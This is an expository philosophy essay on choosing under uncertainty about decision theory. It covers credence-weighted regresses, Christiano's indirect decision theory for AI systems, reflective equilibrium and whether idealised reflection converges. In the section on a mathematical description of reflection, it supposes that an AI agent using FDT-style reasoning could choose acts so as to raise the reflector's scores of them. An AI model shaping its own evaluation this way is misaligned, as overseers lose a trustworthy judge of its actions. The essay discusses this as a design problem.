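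Stubborn evaluators can also change which act ranks higher when the agent gives them very little credence. In another of Trammell's examples, one act has a 99% chance of being worth 1 and is otherwise worth nothing, while a second act is worth 0.0001 for certain. At every level the agent has a credence of 99% in taking the expected value and 1% in taking the lowest possible value. The lowest value for the first act is always 0, so its expected value is 0.99 at the first level, 0.98 at the second, and 0.99ⁿ at the nth. From level 917 onwards it is below 0.0001, and the second act ranks higher. Trammell finds this deeply counterintuitive, but he can't completely rule out stubborn rules. The convergence results only require the agent to give stubborn rules no credence at occasional levels, but an agent with some credence in them at every level fails even that condition.

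MacAskill constructs a case in which the recommended act changes at every level. Sophie has a credence of 18/23 in a rule that maximises expected value and 5/23 in a risk-averse rule that first takes the square root of each value, measured from the worst option. The two rules value her options as follows:

| | Expected-value rule | Risk-averse rule |
|---|---|---|
| Option A | 1 | 0 |
| Option B | 0 | 4 |

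Option B has the higher expected value (20/23 against 18/23), so the expected-value rule favours it at the next level. The risk-averse rule favours option A, which has the higher expected square root (18/23 against 10/23), and this preference is four times as strong. MacAskill rescales the values so that the table looks the same with A and B exchanged. Each further level exchanges them again, forever.

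Trammell objects to rescaling one level separately, because he thinks the values at every level should be on one scale. He also considers the square-root rule incoherent as stated, because its results depend on the values' arbitrary units. This is a good objection to the example, but it again relies on a common scale for every theory and every rule. Someone who doubts that EDT and CDT share a scale will also doubt that the regress converges.

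### Stopping the regress

On the philosopher Brian Weatherson's view, the regress never starts, because what a person ought to do doesn't depend on her uncertainty about norms. He developed this view mainly for moral questions, and he also holds that there is no right or wrong way to respond to such uncertainty. In Newcomb's problem, his view implies that if CDT is correct, the agent should take both boxes even if she is 99% sure that EDT is correct. Her uncertainty about what is in the opaque box still matters, because CDT takes account of it.

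The obvious objection is that she can't use this advice without knowing which theory is correct. Weatherson replies that every theory is open to the same objection. A philosopher who recommends weighting theories by credence also applies a standard to people who may sincerely reject it. If some standard must apply even to people who doubt it, that standard might as well be the correct decision theory.

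A case from MacAskill makes this hard to accept. An agent faces both of his high-stakes problems at once. She takes both opaque boxes either way, and decides whether to take the clear box with the gum, the clear box with the wish, both or neither. EDT recommends taking neither, and CDT recommends taking both. If she takes only the wish, she loses a stick of gum according to each theory. If she chooses anything else, she loses a million lives according to at least one of them. It seems she ought to take only the wish, although she knows this is a mistake according to both theories.

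Weatherson could grant that this is the least serious mistake to risk and still deny that it is what she ought to do. But people who ask what to do when they are unsure usually want this sort of advice, which his view does not provide.

The philosopher Christian Tarsney accepts Weatherson's point that some norm must apply to people whether or not they believe it, but he proposes a different norm, the enkratic principle, which requires people to respond properly to their own beliefs about what they have reason to do. Under this principle, an agent who is unsure between decision theories has to take that uncertainty into account. But her doubts about the principle itself don't change what it requires of her, so the regress ends at the second level.

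This requires an exact version of the principle. In one version, the agent should maximise expected value over the theories, as in the weighting rule. Tarsney is inclined towards a more cautious version based on stochastic dominance, which rules out an option only if another is at least as likely to reach each level of value and more likely to reach at least one.

In the standard problem, suppose the agent thinks the opaque box is 50% likely to be full. One-boxing is then worth $990,000 according to EDT and $500,000 according to CDT, while two-boxing is worth $11,000 and $501,000 respectively. If she thinks the theories equally likely, both versions recommend one-boxing, because its higher value exceeds two-boxing's higher value and its lower value exceeds two-boxing's lower value. If her credence in EDT is 10%, the expected-value version still recommends one-boxing, but the cautious version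 permits either act. Two-boxing has a 90% chance of being worth at least $501,000, compared with 10% for one-boxing, but only one-boxing could be worth $990,000. An agent with this credence who can't tell which version is correct doesn't know whether she may take both boxes, even if, as Tarsney holds, the correct version applies to her whether or not she can identify it.

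## Defining the right choice as the verdict of idealised reflection

A person who can't decide between EDT and CDT could ask what she would conclude if she could think for as long as she liked. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, builds a proposal on this idea in Arbital's *Indirect decision theory*. He wants an AI system to act well on his behalf before anyone has settled which decision theory is correct, and he thinks he can leave that question to the system. A person could also use the proposal to make her own choices.

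### From worlds to acts

Christiano starts with values. He thinks a utility function U, which gives every possible world a number, could probably describe his preferences. But he doesn't know this function and doubts that it has a simple description, so he defines it indirectly:

U(w) = how good I would judge world w to be after an idealised process of reflection

The philosopher Nick Bostrom calls this approach indirect normativity. The EA Forum's *Indirect normativity* describes it as specifying an AI system's values by reference to something else, such as what a rational agent would value under idealised conditions.

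A system with these values should perform the act a with the highest

E[U(w) | do(a)]

which is the expected value of U if the agent does a. To calculate it, the agent needs a probability distribution over possible worlds and a meaning for "if I do a". CDT and EDT disagree about that meaning, so reflection on worlds settles what the agent values without settling how it should choose.

Christiano therefore lets reflection judge acts directly:

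U′(a) = how good I would judge act a to be after an idealised process of reflection

The agent performs the act with the highest E[U′(a)]. This expression contains no "if I do a", because the expectation is over the possible verdicts on each act rather than the worlds the act might lead to. The reflector (the person doing the imagined thinking) still has to consider what would happen if the agent did a, but she can work out what that "if" means as part of her reflection.

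Christiano admits that this feels a bit like cheating but thinks the feeling is an illusion. Any successful AI system will have to reason about quantities like E[U(w) | do(a)]. A new definition can't remove that computational problem, but it might keep people from committing too early to one account of what the expression means. He also thinks U′ may be easier to define than U. Worlds are so large and complex that someone might have to become a very different person to evaluate them, whereas acts are "close to home".

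### Newcomb's problem before the theory is settled

Suppose an agent faces Newcomb's problem with the usual prizes. She thinks there is a 60% chance that after idealised reflection she would score the acts as EDT does, and a 40% chance that she would score them as CDT does, using a 50% probability that the opaque box is full.

| | Score if the verdict agrees with EDT (60%) | Score if the verdict agrees with CDT (40%) | Expected score |
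|---|---|---|---|
| One box | 990,000 | 500,000 | 794,000 |
| Two boxes | 11,000 | 501,000 | 207,000 |

She takes one box, although she still doesn't know which theory is right.

The arithmetic is the same as in MacAskill's weighting rule, but the probabilities are about what she would conclude after idealised reflection, and she might conclude that both theories are wrong. She can include a theory that nobody has thought of yet if she has some idea of how it would score the acts. She can also be unsure whether reflection would lead her to judge single acts or whole policies, as UDT does.

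The scores in the table also show how much it is worth to finish thinking before choosing. If the agent in Newcomb's problem could learn the verdict first, she would take one box in the first case and both in the second, for an expected score of

0.6 × 990,000 + 0.4 × 501,000 = 794,400

This is 400 more than she expects from taking one box now, so she shouldn't pay more than $400 to learn the verdict. If the clear box held $490,000, the better act would score 990,000 and the worse one 500,000 whichever theory the verdict agreed with, and learning the verdict would be worth $196,000. An agent that maximises E[U′(a)] can therefore have good reason to study decision theory, and can act sensibly before it finishes.

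### What the agent still has to supply

The agent needs beliefs about the verdict. She might form them from which arguments she finds persuasive, or from how people's opinions change after years of study. But she needs a prior to interpret this evidence, so a probability distribution over verdicts replaces the distribution over worlds. Her uncertainty is also partly logical, because what she already knows about herself may imply what she would conclude, even though she hasn't yet done the thinking.

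The agent must also decide whether to treat her own choice as evidence about the verdict, as in MacAskill's case of Sophie. Suppose the clear box holds $490,000, and she thinks that choosing two boxes would be a sign that she'd agree with CDT on reflection. Her probability that the verdict agrees with EDT is 60% now, but would be 65% after taking one box and 25% after taking both.

| | Expected score with her present beliefs | Expected score with the beliefs she would have after choosing |
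|---|---|---|
| One box | 794,000 | 818,500 |
| Two boxes | 696,000 | 867,500 |

Christiano's formula uses an ordinary expectation, as in the middle column, so it recommends taking one box. A committed supporter of EDT would use the right-hand column and take both boxes. So although the formula contains no "if I do a", it gives the causal answer whenever an act is evidence about what its agent would conclude.

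The scores also need a common scale, for the same reason as in the weighting rule. Whoever defines U′ can supply one by telling the reflector to score a guaranteed gain of $1,000,000 at 1,000,000 and no gain at zero. The reflector could follow this instruction whichever theory she ended up with, but it fixes in advance how mistakes under different theories compare.

The definition of U′ also gives no reason to maximise its expectation instead of acting on the most likely verdict. Leaving this choice to reflection would restart the regress, because the agent would be unsure of that verdict too. Christiano simply adopts maximising expectation as the rule. This is reasonable for someone who has to design an agent, but it doesn't justify the rule to someone who doubts it.

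### What the reflector has to know

Judging an act demands more than judging a world, because the judge has to work out where the act would lead instead of taking the whole history as given. In *Indirect decision theory*, Christiano gives two reasons for thinking that this extra demand isn't a big problem. The first is that the reflector only needs to be as wise as the agent she guides. A good consequence that is hard to foresee affects the agent's choice only if the agent can foresee that the reflector would approve. The second is that people who would trust reflection with the entire future are already relying on it for something much harder than understanding the consequences of acts today.

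Requiring the reflector to be as wise as the agent could still be demanding. Suppose an AI system discovers that the predictor in Newcomb's problem fills the opaque box by tossing a coin, but the reflector would never find this out. She would still think the predictor is 99% accurate and might score one-boxing far above two-boxing. The system could predict her verdict perfectly and take one box, although CDT and EDT would both recommend taking two given what the system knows. So the reflector needs the system's information as well as good judgement. But someone also has to specify which information she should ignore, since a reflector who could see inside the opaque box might always favour taking both.

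Christiano's second reply works for people who already accept U as an account of their values. But someone who would judge whole worlds wisely might not be good at forecasting, and U′ depends on both abilities.

Christiano's own main reservation concerns how people will build capable AI systems. Such systems are unlikely to list every act, calculate an expectation for each and pick the highest. They may have to think about how to think, and their behaviour may come from many parts, some of which pursue goals while others follow rules of thumb. Maximising E[U(w)] might be a useful aim for organising these parts, and he isn't sure that E[U′(a)] could replace it.

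A chess program illustrates the difference. From the goal of reaching a winning position, its designers can derive smaller goals, such as protecting the king, and assign them to different parts of the program. With a list of scores for the next move, the program could choose what to play, but the list might not help it choose which lines to analyse. The reflector could score those internal steps too, but she would then have to understand in detail how the program works. Christiano considers this the best reason to study decision theory today, though he thinks people often overstate the case for studying it and isn't yet convinced that AI systems can't take over the work.

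### A mathematical description of reflection

The phrase "an idealised process of reflection" is too vague to put into a program. Christiano (2012) had already proposed a more exact version in *A formalization of indirect normativity*. As far as he knew, it was the first precisely specified goal that wouldn't obviously have terrible consequences if an AI pursued it without restrictions, though he didn't think it solved the problem of controlling AI. Replying to the question *What is paul-boxing?*, he said the proposal's two main ideas were to model a person from her observed behaviour and to work out what she would do in a favourable environment.

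A full specification along these lines would contain:

- **A model of the person.** One records what she perceives and how she responds, then takes the simplest model that fits the record. If simplicity means program length, x₁, x₂, … are the recorded inputs and y₁, y₂, … the responses, the model M is the shortest program for which M(x₁, …, xₜ) = yₜ at every recorded time t.
- **An environment.** This fixes everything the modelled person perceives while she reflects, including any books, computers or colleagues she can consult.
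- **An ending and an answer.** A rule determines when the reflection stops and which part of her output counts as the verdict.

The original proposal was for a utility function. To get U′(a), one could add a description of the act and the agent's situation to the modelled person's first input, and have her return a number. The specification doesn't refer to what acts cause or what they are evidence for, so one can write it down without choosing between CDT and EDT.

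*Thoughts on the Value-Loading Problem* (2023) compares the result of idealised reflection to the number of primes below 2^(2^100), which is exactly defined although nobody could ever count them. Mathematicians can still estimate this number very accurately, and the hope is that an AI system could estimate the result of reflection. But the estimate for primes relies on a theorem about how they become rarer among larger numbers, and there is no comparable theorem about what people conclude after centuries of thought.

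A slightly faulty model of a brain might behave nothing like the person. Christiano replies that this makes a person easier to specify, because faulty models soon make predictions that contradict the record and can be ruled out. This is a good reply for situations similar to those in the record, but the record may contain nothing like a century of reflection with a powerful computer. Two models that fit the record perfectly could reach different verdicts in that environment.

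*Thoughts on the Value-Loading Problem* also objects that choices that seem technical can involve decisions about values. Hunger makes people less charitable and worse at reasoning, so a designer might leave it out of the model of a person. But the capacity to go hungry may also help people care about others who suffer. Similarly, a designer might leave out fear because they think it distorts judgement, which could make the modelled person more willing to take the box with the bomb in MacAskill's Bomb. A critic of FDT could answer that fear helps people appreciate how bad it is to burn to death.

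The specification also has to prevent the agent from influencing the verdict. Suppose the reflector scores acts partly by predicting what the agent will do. An agent that uses FDT-style reasoning could then treat her scores as dependent on its own decision, and choose so as to make them high. One remedy is to forbid the reflector from predicting the agent. But she might need such predictions to judge an act well, for example when the agent has to coordinate with its own later choices.

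### Considered judgement as a fixed point

In Arbital's *Implementing our considered judgment*, Christiano describes another way to idealise reflection. The person has only a few days for each question, but she can consult an oracle that immediately gives her own considered judgement on any other question. Let J be the function that gives the oracle's answers, and let R(J) be the function that gives hers when she can consult J. Then J is her considered judgement if

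J = R(J)

so that further reflection with the oracle's help leaves the answers unchanged. Brouwer's fixed-point theorem guarantees that at least one such J exists, provided its answers can be random.

She could find out whether White can force a win in a chess position by asking J about every position that White can reach in one move. Each answer comes from the same process, applied one move later, and the chain ends at positions where the game is over. If she handles games that loop carefully, she could judge chess perfectly while thinking about each position for only a few days. In Newcomb's problem, she could ask J whether an objection to CDT has a good reply, whether she has overlooked a theory, or how to approach the question.

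But the rules of chess settle who has won when the game ends, whereas a chain of questions about Newcomb's problem might end with an intuition about a case such as Bomb, where people disagree and no rule settles who is right.

Being a fixed point doesn't make J right, just as a self-endorsing decision theory can be wrong. Christiano imagines an answer that works like a virus, leading anyone who reads it to give the same answer to whatever question they are considering. If J gave this answer to every question, it would satisfy J = R(J). He thinks this extreme case is unlikely, because a person can answer some questions without help. He also expects that a person who scrutinised her reasoning in enough detail could remove errors faster than she introduced them, but he offers this as an intuition.

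### Defining, testing and finding the right theory

One could define "the right decision theory for me" as the theory I would endorse after idealised reflection. Arbital's *Extrapolated volition (normative moral theory)* presents a similar view of ethics, on which the question "What is right?" is about the result of extrapolating how we currently make decisions, for example by supposing that we knew more. If "right" is defined this way, an ideal reflector can't endorse the wrong theory.

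The definition doesn't help the reflector reach her verdict, though. It turns the question of which theory is right into the question of which she would endorse, and she still needs a reason to endorse one. Presumably she will rely on cases and principles like those in the dispute over FDT. A critic can then say that those reasons make the theory right, and that she only recognises this when she endorses it. A defender can reply that a good reason is just one that would persuade an ideal reasoner, but must then explain what makes the reasoner ideal without mentioning good reasons. The definition also allows different theories to be right for different people, unless they would all reach the same verdict.

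Someone who believes there is an independent fact about which theory is right could use reflection to test which one it is, rather than to define it, but the test might give the wrong result. Christiano notes that a four-year-old's considered judgement about political economy would probably be no better than her first reaction, even with the oracle. He hopes adults are different, because they know to ask how they should approach a question. Even if they aren't different enough, he expects their considered judgement to be much wiser than their current judgement.

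The possibility of error changes what the probabilities in the Newcomb example mean. If reflection defines the right theory, a 60% chance that the verdict agrees with EDT is a 60% chance that EDT is right. Suppose instead that either EDT or CDT is right as a matter of independent fact, and that reflection identifies the right one 80% of the time. If c is the probability that EDT is right, then

0.8c + 0.2 × (1 − c) = 0.6

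and c is about 67%. An agent who wants to follow the right theory should use the 67%, whereas one who wants to do what she would approve of on reflection should use the 60%. She takes one box on either figure in the standard problem, but she could choose differently in a problem with more evenly balanced stakes.

Christiano doesn't have to say whether reflection defines the right theory or only tests for it. He can have an agent maximise E[U′(a)] as long as he trusts the verdict of reflection more than his present opinion. But he needs a procedure that an agent can carry out, and nobody can run the imagined reflection. In Arbital's *Human arguments and AI control*, he suggests a more practical standard, by which an act is good to the extent that he would judge it good after hearing a detailed explanation of its advantages, disadvantages and alternatives. AI systems trained to be persuasive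 would write the explanations, so the standard works only if people can tell good acts from bad ones when the arguments on each side are as persuasive as possible.

Christiano proposes testing this with human experts who have no stake in the truth and a judge who doesn't understand their subject. One expert might recommend an answer and another argue against it, with a reward for whoever persuades the judge. Researchers could then compare the judge's answer with a known fact or with what the experts really believe. Newcomb's problem has no known answer, and specialists in decision theory disagree about it, so success in other subjects would support the approach only indirectly.

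*Implementing our considered judgment* describes a different procedure, which assumes a very powerful predictor. The predictor sees a log of earlier questions with a person's answers, and predicts her answer to each new one. In 99% of cases the system uses this prediction. In the other 1%, it also picks a training question. The person works through this question for a few days, with the predictor acting as J, and the system adds her answer to the log. If the predictions are perfect, they satisfy J = R(J).

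Christiano found a flaw in his first version, which picked the training questions at random. Nearly all random strings of text are meaningless, so a predictor could be right about 99.999% of them and wrong about every question anyone wanted to ask. He fixed this by having the predictor generate training questions that resemble the ones people put to it. Such training can correct the predictor when it misjudges what the person would say, but if she would make the same mistake about Newcomb's problem every time she considered it, a perfect predictor would reproduce that mistake.

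## Whether unlimited reflection would reach one verdict

A person can define the right decision theory as the one she would endorse after idealised reflection only if that reflection would lead her to exactly one theory. If she could end up endorsing EDT or CDT depending on what she read first, "the verdict" would be ambiguous, and so would U′(a), Christiano's score for an act. The same problem arises in ethics, where philosophers have long tried to define what is right or good as what ideal thinking would conclude.

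### Reflective equilibrium

John Rawls's *A Theory of Justice* (1971) gives the best-known description of such thinking, the method of reflective equilibrium, which both sides use in arguing about Bomb. Knight explains in *Reflective Equilibrium* that a person starts with her considered judgements, which she makes when she is well informed, calm and has nothing to gain from the answer. She then adjusts judgements and principles until they agree. In a narrow equilibrium she only smooths out irregularities in the judgements she began with. In a wide one she considers every set of principles she might plausibly accept, along with the relevant arguments, and may change her mind completely.

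Rawls doubted that anyone could finish a wide search. He also accepted that even one person might have several equilibria, and that the course of her reflection might affect which one she reached. David Lewis, whom Baumberger and Brun quote, used the plural when he wrote of finding out what equilibria there are.

There is some evidence that the course of reflection affects its verdict. Knight cites a study by Schwitzgebel and Cushman in which professional philosophers' judgements varied with the order and wording of the cases, and neither reflection nor expertise reduced the effect. Defenders of Rawls's method reply that the reflector can learn about such effects and correct for them. This works if she knows what she would judge without them. But if reading Bomb before the hitchhiker case moves her towards CDT, and reading it afterwards moves her towards FDT, she has no neutral order to compare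 these with.

Two formal models make the process more exact. *Making Reflective Equilibrium Precise*, by Beisbart, Betz and Brun, models an agent who alternates between two steps. She picks the theory that best combines fitting her current commitments with being systematic, then picks the commitments that best combine fitting that theory with staying close to her original ones. She stops when neither step changes anything. But someone has to decide how much weight each of these aims gets. An agent who puts a lot of weight on being systematic might keep FDT and give up her verdict on Bomb, while one who puts more weight on her original commitments might do the reverse.

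Baumgaertner and Lassiter (2023), in *Convergence and Shared Reflective Equilibrium*, simulate agents who consider cases one at a time. When a principle conflicts with an intuition, an agent can ignore the intuition, postpone the case, change the principle or tolerate a looser fit between principle and case. Every agent is guaranteed to reach an equilibrium, but agents working alone tend to reach different ones. They diverge less if they share starting principles, intuitions or ways of handling conflict, but they can still diverge when they have much of this in common. The agents classify strings of yes-or-no features, which is far simpler than choosing a decision theory, and Baumgaertner and Lassiter suspect that real communities agree more because their members talk to each other. Still, the result is a reason not to assume that people who reason correctly from the same starting point must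 reach the same conclusion.

### Ideal advisers and their critics

Ideal-adviser theories say more about the person who would emerge from ideal thinking than about the process. In 1952 Roderick Firth analysed moral claims as claims about the reactions of an ideal observer who knows all the non-moral facts, imagines them vividly and has no personal stake. Richard Brandt called a desire rational if it would survive "cognitive psychotherapy", in which a person repeatedly and vividly considers the relevant facts. Peter Railton identified a person's good with what a fully informed version of her, free of errors in reasoning, would want her actual self to want. Michael Smith gave a similar account of reasons for action, and argued that when we talk about reasons we presuppose that fully rational people would converge on the same desires.

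David Velleman objected to Brandt that people can represent the same facts vividly in many ways, each with its own effect on what they want. This objection carries over to decision theory. An accurate description of Newcomb's problem can emphasise either the friend who has looked inside the opaque box or the many one-boxers who became rich. Full information includes both descriptions but doesn't determine how much attention to give each.

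Other objections mainly concern values. David Sobel argued in 1994 that a single adviser couldn't appreciate every life open to a person, because she would have to live some of them to understand them, and living one would change how she experienced the next. He added that the limits these theories remove help to shape how people value things (quoted in Murphy 1999). Rosati (1995), in *Persons, Perspectives, and Full Information Accounts of the Good*, asks how someone could compare a religious life with a secular one when she would become a different person, with different loves and hates, in each. A reflector can understand one-boxing without living as a one-boxer, and the prizes are sums of money, so the difficulty arises only where a puzzle depends on what the agent cares about, such as whether she minds what happens to her copies.

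According to Norlin's (1995) review, Rosati also holds that a person's good must connect with what she cares about. An adviser who has become very unlike her may lack that connection. The same worry applies to decision theory. Someone who finds it absurd to take the box with the bomb can ask why she should burn to death just because an unrecognisable version of herself would approve.

David Enoch's "Why Idealize?" (2005) is the most direct challenge to the definition. A person has reason to check her watch's battery because the watch may show the wrong time. If the watch's reading determined the correct time, a flat battery wouldn't matter. Likewise, if a person's verdict makes a decision theory right for her, it isn't clear why the verdict has to come from careful reflection rather than a hasty guess.

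Sobel (2009), in *Subjectivism and Idealization*, answers with the example of testing which flavour of ice cream someone likes best. The testers clean her palate between flavours and vary the order so that she learns what each one is like, without assuming that any flavour is best apart from her preferences. Enoch rejected this answer in *Idealizing Still Not Off the Hook*. It only partly works for decision theory. Reflection can help people understand a theory more accurately, for example by making them notice that UDT tells them to pay Omega after losing the toss. But two people can understand Newcomb's problem equally well and still disagree about it, so reflection has to do more than acquaint them with the options if it is to bring them to agree.

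Joe Carlsmith (2021), in *On the limits of idealized values*, thinks such theories get some of their appeal from easy cases. In one, a man dotes on a puppy that is really an unconscious robot, and would stop if he knew. Information would correct his mistake about how to get what he wants. But real people have conflicting desires and intuitions, and full information doesn't settle which to give up. Carlsmith falls back on two modest claims, that people can make mistakes in pursuing what they already value and that they can choose how far to trust various hypothetical versions of themselves. A decision theorist can't fall back on these so easily, because CDT and EDT disagree about what counts as a mistake in pursuing money.

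### Reflection as a repeated step

Reflection can be modelled as a map G that takes each decision theory D to the theory a person would endorse after one more round of reflection, starting from D. Applying G repeatedly gives a sequence of theories, which may or may not reach a fixed point. G describes how she changes her mind about which theory is correct, whereas the move from CDT to Son-of-CDT came from asking which program an agent would install.

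Here are three invented maps for a person who considers only CDT, EDT and UDT. An arrow stands for one round.

| Pattern | Paths | Where she ends |
|---|---|---|
| One fixed point | CDT → EDT → UDT → UDT | UDT from any start |
| Two fixed points | CDT → CDT, and EDT → UDT → UDT | CDT if she starts there, otherwise UDT |
| A cycle | UDT → CDT → EDT → CDT → EDT … | Nowhere |

Reflection can lead from each of the three theories to any of the three, so there are 27 possible maps. In nine of them, every start leads to the same fixed point. Another seven have no cycle but at least two fixed points, and the remaining 11 contain a cycle. Real reflection isn't a random map, so these counts aren't probabilities. But someone who claims that reflection converges on one theory from every start needs a reason for ruling out the other 18 maps.

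If a person judged each argument by the theory she already held, CDT and EDT would both be fixed points, since CDT supports the argument from the friend and EDT supports the one from the record of past players. If she instead looked in each round for the worst case for her current theory and switched to a theory that handled it, she would cycle. She would leave CDT for EDT because of the wealthy one-boxers, then return to CDT because of the harmless cigarette. If she remembered earlier rounds, she would notice the cycle and could look for another theory. FDT handles both cases, but Bomb is a difficult case for it.

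In *Choosing for Changing Selves*, Pettigrew (2018) describes people whose values follow the same two patterns. Aneri can become a police officer or a conservation officer. Conservation work suits her current values, but police work would lead her to value conformity and would then suit her, so she would endorse either choice after making it. Cheragh is deciding whether to write a novel. If she writes it, her literary standards will rise until the book falls short of them, and she will wish she hadn't written it. If she doesn't, her standards will stay the same and she will wish she had.

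Small differences at the start can also grow. Suppose a person divides her credence between EDT and CDT, with c in EDT. In each round she considers three arguments, and because people tend to be persuaded by what they half believe already, each independently strikes her as favouring EDT with probability c. Her new credence is the probability that at least two of them do:

G(c) = 3c² − 2c³

If she starts at 45%, her credence falls to 42.5% after one round and 1.7% after seven. If she starts at 55%, it rises to 98.3% after seven. Someone who instead moved halfway towards 60% in each round would approach 60% from any starting point. Whether reflection leads to the same verdict from every starting point can therefore depend on how strongly a person's present opinion affects how she judges new arguments.

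The result of her reflection also depends on what she considers and when, so G should have a second input for the material of each round. Carlsmith imagines an altruist who learns that a novel containing no falsehoods or errors of logic would turn him into an egoist. He would call this brainwashing before reading the novel and insight afterwards. One could rule out persuasion that works whatever its content, such as that of a speaker who can convince anyone of anything, but the novel might persuade people because of its content. A brilliant book in favour of CDT could present the same difficulty. Two idealised readers who read every book in the library might still disagree because one read that book first and the other read it last.

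### Who directs the reflection

Somebody has to decide what the reflector considers, in what order, and when she stops. If she decides for herself, she needs a way of making decisions. Suppose an agent will act on her verdict in Newcomb's problem, and the predictor has already tried to foresee that verdict. It currently favours one box. She thinks a further round has a 20% chance of changing it to two boxes, which the predictor would probably have foreseen. If she uses EDT to decide whether to go on, stopping is worth $990,000 and continuing is worth

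0.8 × $990,000 + 0.2 × $11,000 = $794,200

so she stops. If she uses CDT, another round gives her a 20% chance of gaining $1,000, so she continues as long as it costs her less than $200. After ten such rounds she has an 89% chance of having switched to two boxes, assuming she doesn't switch back. In this example, the theory she uses to manage her reflection makes its own recommendation the likely verdict.

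Christiano could prevent this by fixing a reading list and a timetable in advance, but the designer would then have to justify those choices. Carlsmith asks what could single out one procedure as right. Facts about the world don't seem to be enough, since they don't determine how much weight to give a simple principle against a strong intuition. The philosopher Nick Beckstead suggested using whatever balance works in subjects with checkable answers, such as physics. Carlsmith asks why a balance that works there should apply where there is no independent truth to find. If there is a fact about which decision theory is right, Beckstead's suggestion is more promising, though success in physics would still be only indirect evidence that the same balance suits decision theory.

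Using the person's present attitudes to choose the reflection procedure instead raises two problems. She may be as torn about how to reflect as she is about Newcomb's problem, and if her present preference is final, she can't be mistaken about it. Appealing to the procedure she would choose after ideal reflection is circular. Self-endorsement is also as weak a test of procedures as it is of decision theories. Carlsmith notes that someone could brainwash a person into valuing only paperclips and believing that the brainwashing had enlightened her.

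Christiano, commenting on the essay, accepted that idealised judgement "doesn't really work as a definition" of what is good, though he still finds it a useful heuristic. He would proceed in small steps, with people at each step endorsing the next, and start with obvious improvements such as removing the threat of extinction or some destructive conflicts. He expects the heuristic to become less useful once people have fixed their most urgent problems, because they will then face hard questions about which kinds of idealisation are best. For decision theory, giving a person more time and quiet seems like a safe step, but choosing how she should weigh Bomb against the hitchhiker does not.

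### What "unlimited" could mean

Suppose the designer has chosen a procedure, and let V(n) be its verdict after n years. The verdict of "unlimited reflection" could mean V(n) for some very large but finite n, such as V(1,000,000), or the limit of V(n) as n grows.

A finite process always reaches a verdict if the procedure requires one at the end, but the length of the process is arbitrary. Carlsmith imagines defining value by what ten copies of a person would want after thinking for a thousand years, with ten more copies checking every step. He then asks why not a hundred copies, or a billion years. A person using the process as advice need only reply that it is better than her present judgement. But if V(1,000,000) defines the right decision theory, and V(1,000,001) would be different, she needs a reason to prefer the earlier verdict.

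Taking the limit avoids an arbitrary stopping point. The verdict converges to a theory if, from some year onwards, V(n) is always that theory. In a cycle, no such year exists. The definition could instead use the proportion of time she endorses each theory, but that proportion may have no limit either. Regular alternation between EDT and CDT would give each theory 50%. But suppose she endorses EDT for one year, CDT for the next ten, EDT for the next 100, and so on, each period ten times as long as the one before. After 111 years she has spent 91% of her time endorsing EDT, and after 1,111 years only 9%. The proportion swings between roughly these figures forever.

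Even when the limit exists, it may be impossible to tell that she has reached it. Suppose she endorses UDT, but would switch to CDT if she ever found a contradiction in the mathematics she uses to apply UDT. If there is no contradiction, her verdict never changes, but checking proofs one after another for a thousand years without finding one doesn't prove that the next proof won't contain one. It is a theorem that no general method can determine, for every computer program, whether the program will ever change its answer again.

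An agent maximising the expectation of U′(a) can handle this, because it needs only probabilities for the eventual verdict. The problem is worse if reflection might never reach a verdict, because U′(a) would have no value in those cases and its expectation would be undefined. The designer could assign a score to those cases, but would have to choose it without the help of the reflection.

### Convergence as evidence of a truth

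A realist about decision theory thinks there is an independent fact about which theory is right, so reflection can only test for it. The realist can easily answer Enoch's question of why we should idealise, because reflection makes our judgements more reliable, just as a new battery makes a watch more reliable. If people reflected separately from different starting points and converged, the realist could treat their agreement as evidence for the theory they reached.

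How strong the evidence is depends on whether the reflectors' errors are independent. Suppose EDT and CDT are equally likely to be right, and that each of three reflectors identifies the right one 80% of the time. If all three endorse EDT and their errors are independent, the probability that EDT is right is

0.8³ ÷ (0.8³ + 0.2³) ≈ 98.5%

If they share every bias, and so always make the same mistake, it stays at 80%. We have some reason to expect shared biases. Peter Singer, whom Knight discusses, argues that people object more to pushing a man off a bridge than to killing him with a runaway trolley because their ancestors faced violence at close quarters. Those ancestors never met near-perfect predictors, so universal agreement on CDT might likewise reflect a habit of thought that had always worked before.

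Disagreement wouldn't refute the realist. The philosopher T. M. Scanlon suggests tracing two people's reflections back to where they diverged and asking which of them made the better choice there. If neither chose worse, they may be equally justified in holding incompatible theories. A realist can accept this, because a justified belief can be false. But if ideal reflection leads some people to EDT and others to CDT, it leads at least some of them to the wrong answer, and the realist has to explain how else anyone could find out which theory is right.

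Carlsmith once thought that a person could follow ideal reflection without settling whether it discovers the right view or makes it right. If reflection always finds an independent truth, she should follow it. If it sometimes fails, it is still her best attempt. If it makes a view right, following it can't go wrong. He is now less confident in this argument because it assumes that she already has a definite procedure to follow.

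### A verdict relative to the person

An anti-realist denies that there is such an independent fact, and can let reflection define which theory is right for a person. This makes it easy to explain why the right theory matters to her. Loeb (1995), in *Full-Information Theories of Individual Good*, asks why a person should take an interest in a good unconnected with her motivations, and one could ask the same about a correct decision theory that she would reject however long she thought. The view is also compatible with disagreement, because different theories can be right for different people.

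But people who argue about Newcomb's problem usually think their opponents are mistaken, not that each side has its own right answer. Enoch makes a similar point about values, which he thinks people ordinarily treat as independent facts. He grants that this objection is weaker against someone who openly proposes to revise ordinary practice. An anti-realist could propose that, and treat arguments about Bomb as attempts to find out what the other person would endorse after more thought.

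Making the verdict relative to the person doesn't help if her own reflection could end in several places. The anti-realist then also has to make it relative to her starting mood or the order in which she reads the arguments, which makes it harder to say why the verdict has any authority over her. Carlsmith suggests tolerating some of this indeterminacy. Some people are bald even though nobody can say exactly how much hair a bald person may have, and hardly any plausible idealised version of Carlsmith would devote its life to eating bricks. Similarly, perhaps every idealised version of a person would reject alphabetical decision theory and tell the student to study for her exam. A vague definition is harmless in clear cases like these, but Newcomb's problem is the sort of case on which those versions might disagree.

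Carlsmith concludes that people partly create their values by choosing, and that no hypothetical self can do this for them. When a friend was distressed that his ideal self might be like Voldemort, Carlsmith answered that the friend could reject that self, even if every procedure led to it. Someone who would arrive at EDT or CDT depending on the order of her reading could likewise pick one of them. Carlsmith thinks such a choice need not be arbitrary, but he doesn't have a worked-out account of how someone makes it without trying to meet a standard. For decision theory, that account would have to describe a way of choosing that didn't already rely on EDT or CDT.

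## A bet on a digit of pi, and why the reasoning seems to run backwards in logical time

Idealised reflection is appealing because people usually judge better after more thought. But more thought seems to do harm in counterfactual mugging when a digit of pi replaces the coin, because an agent who works out the digit loses its reason to accept a bet that looked excellent beforehand.

### Omega bets on a digit

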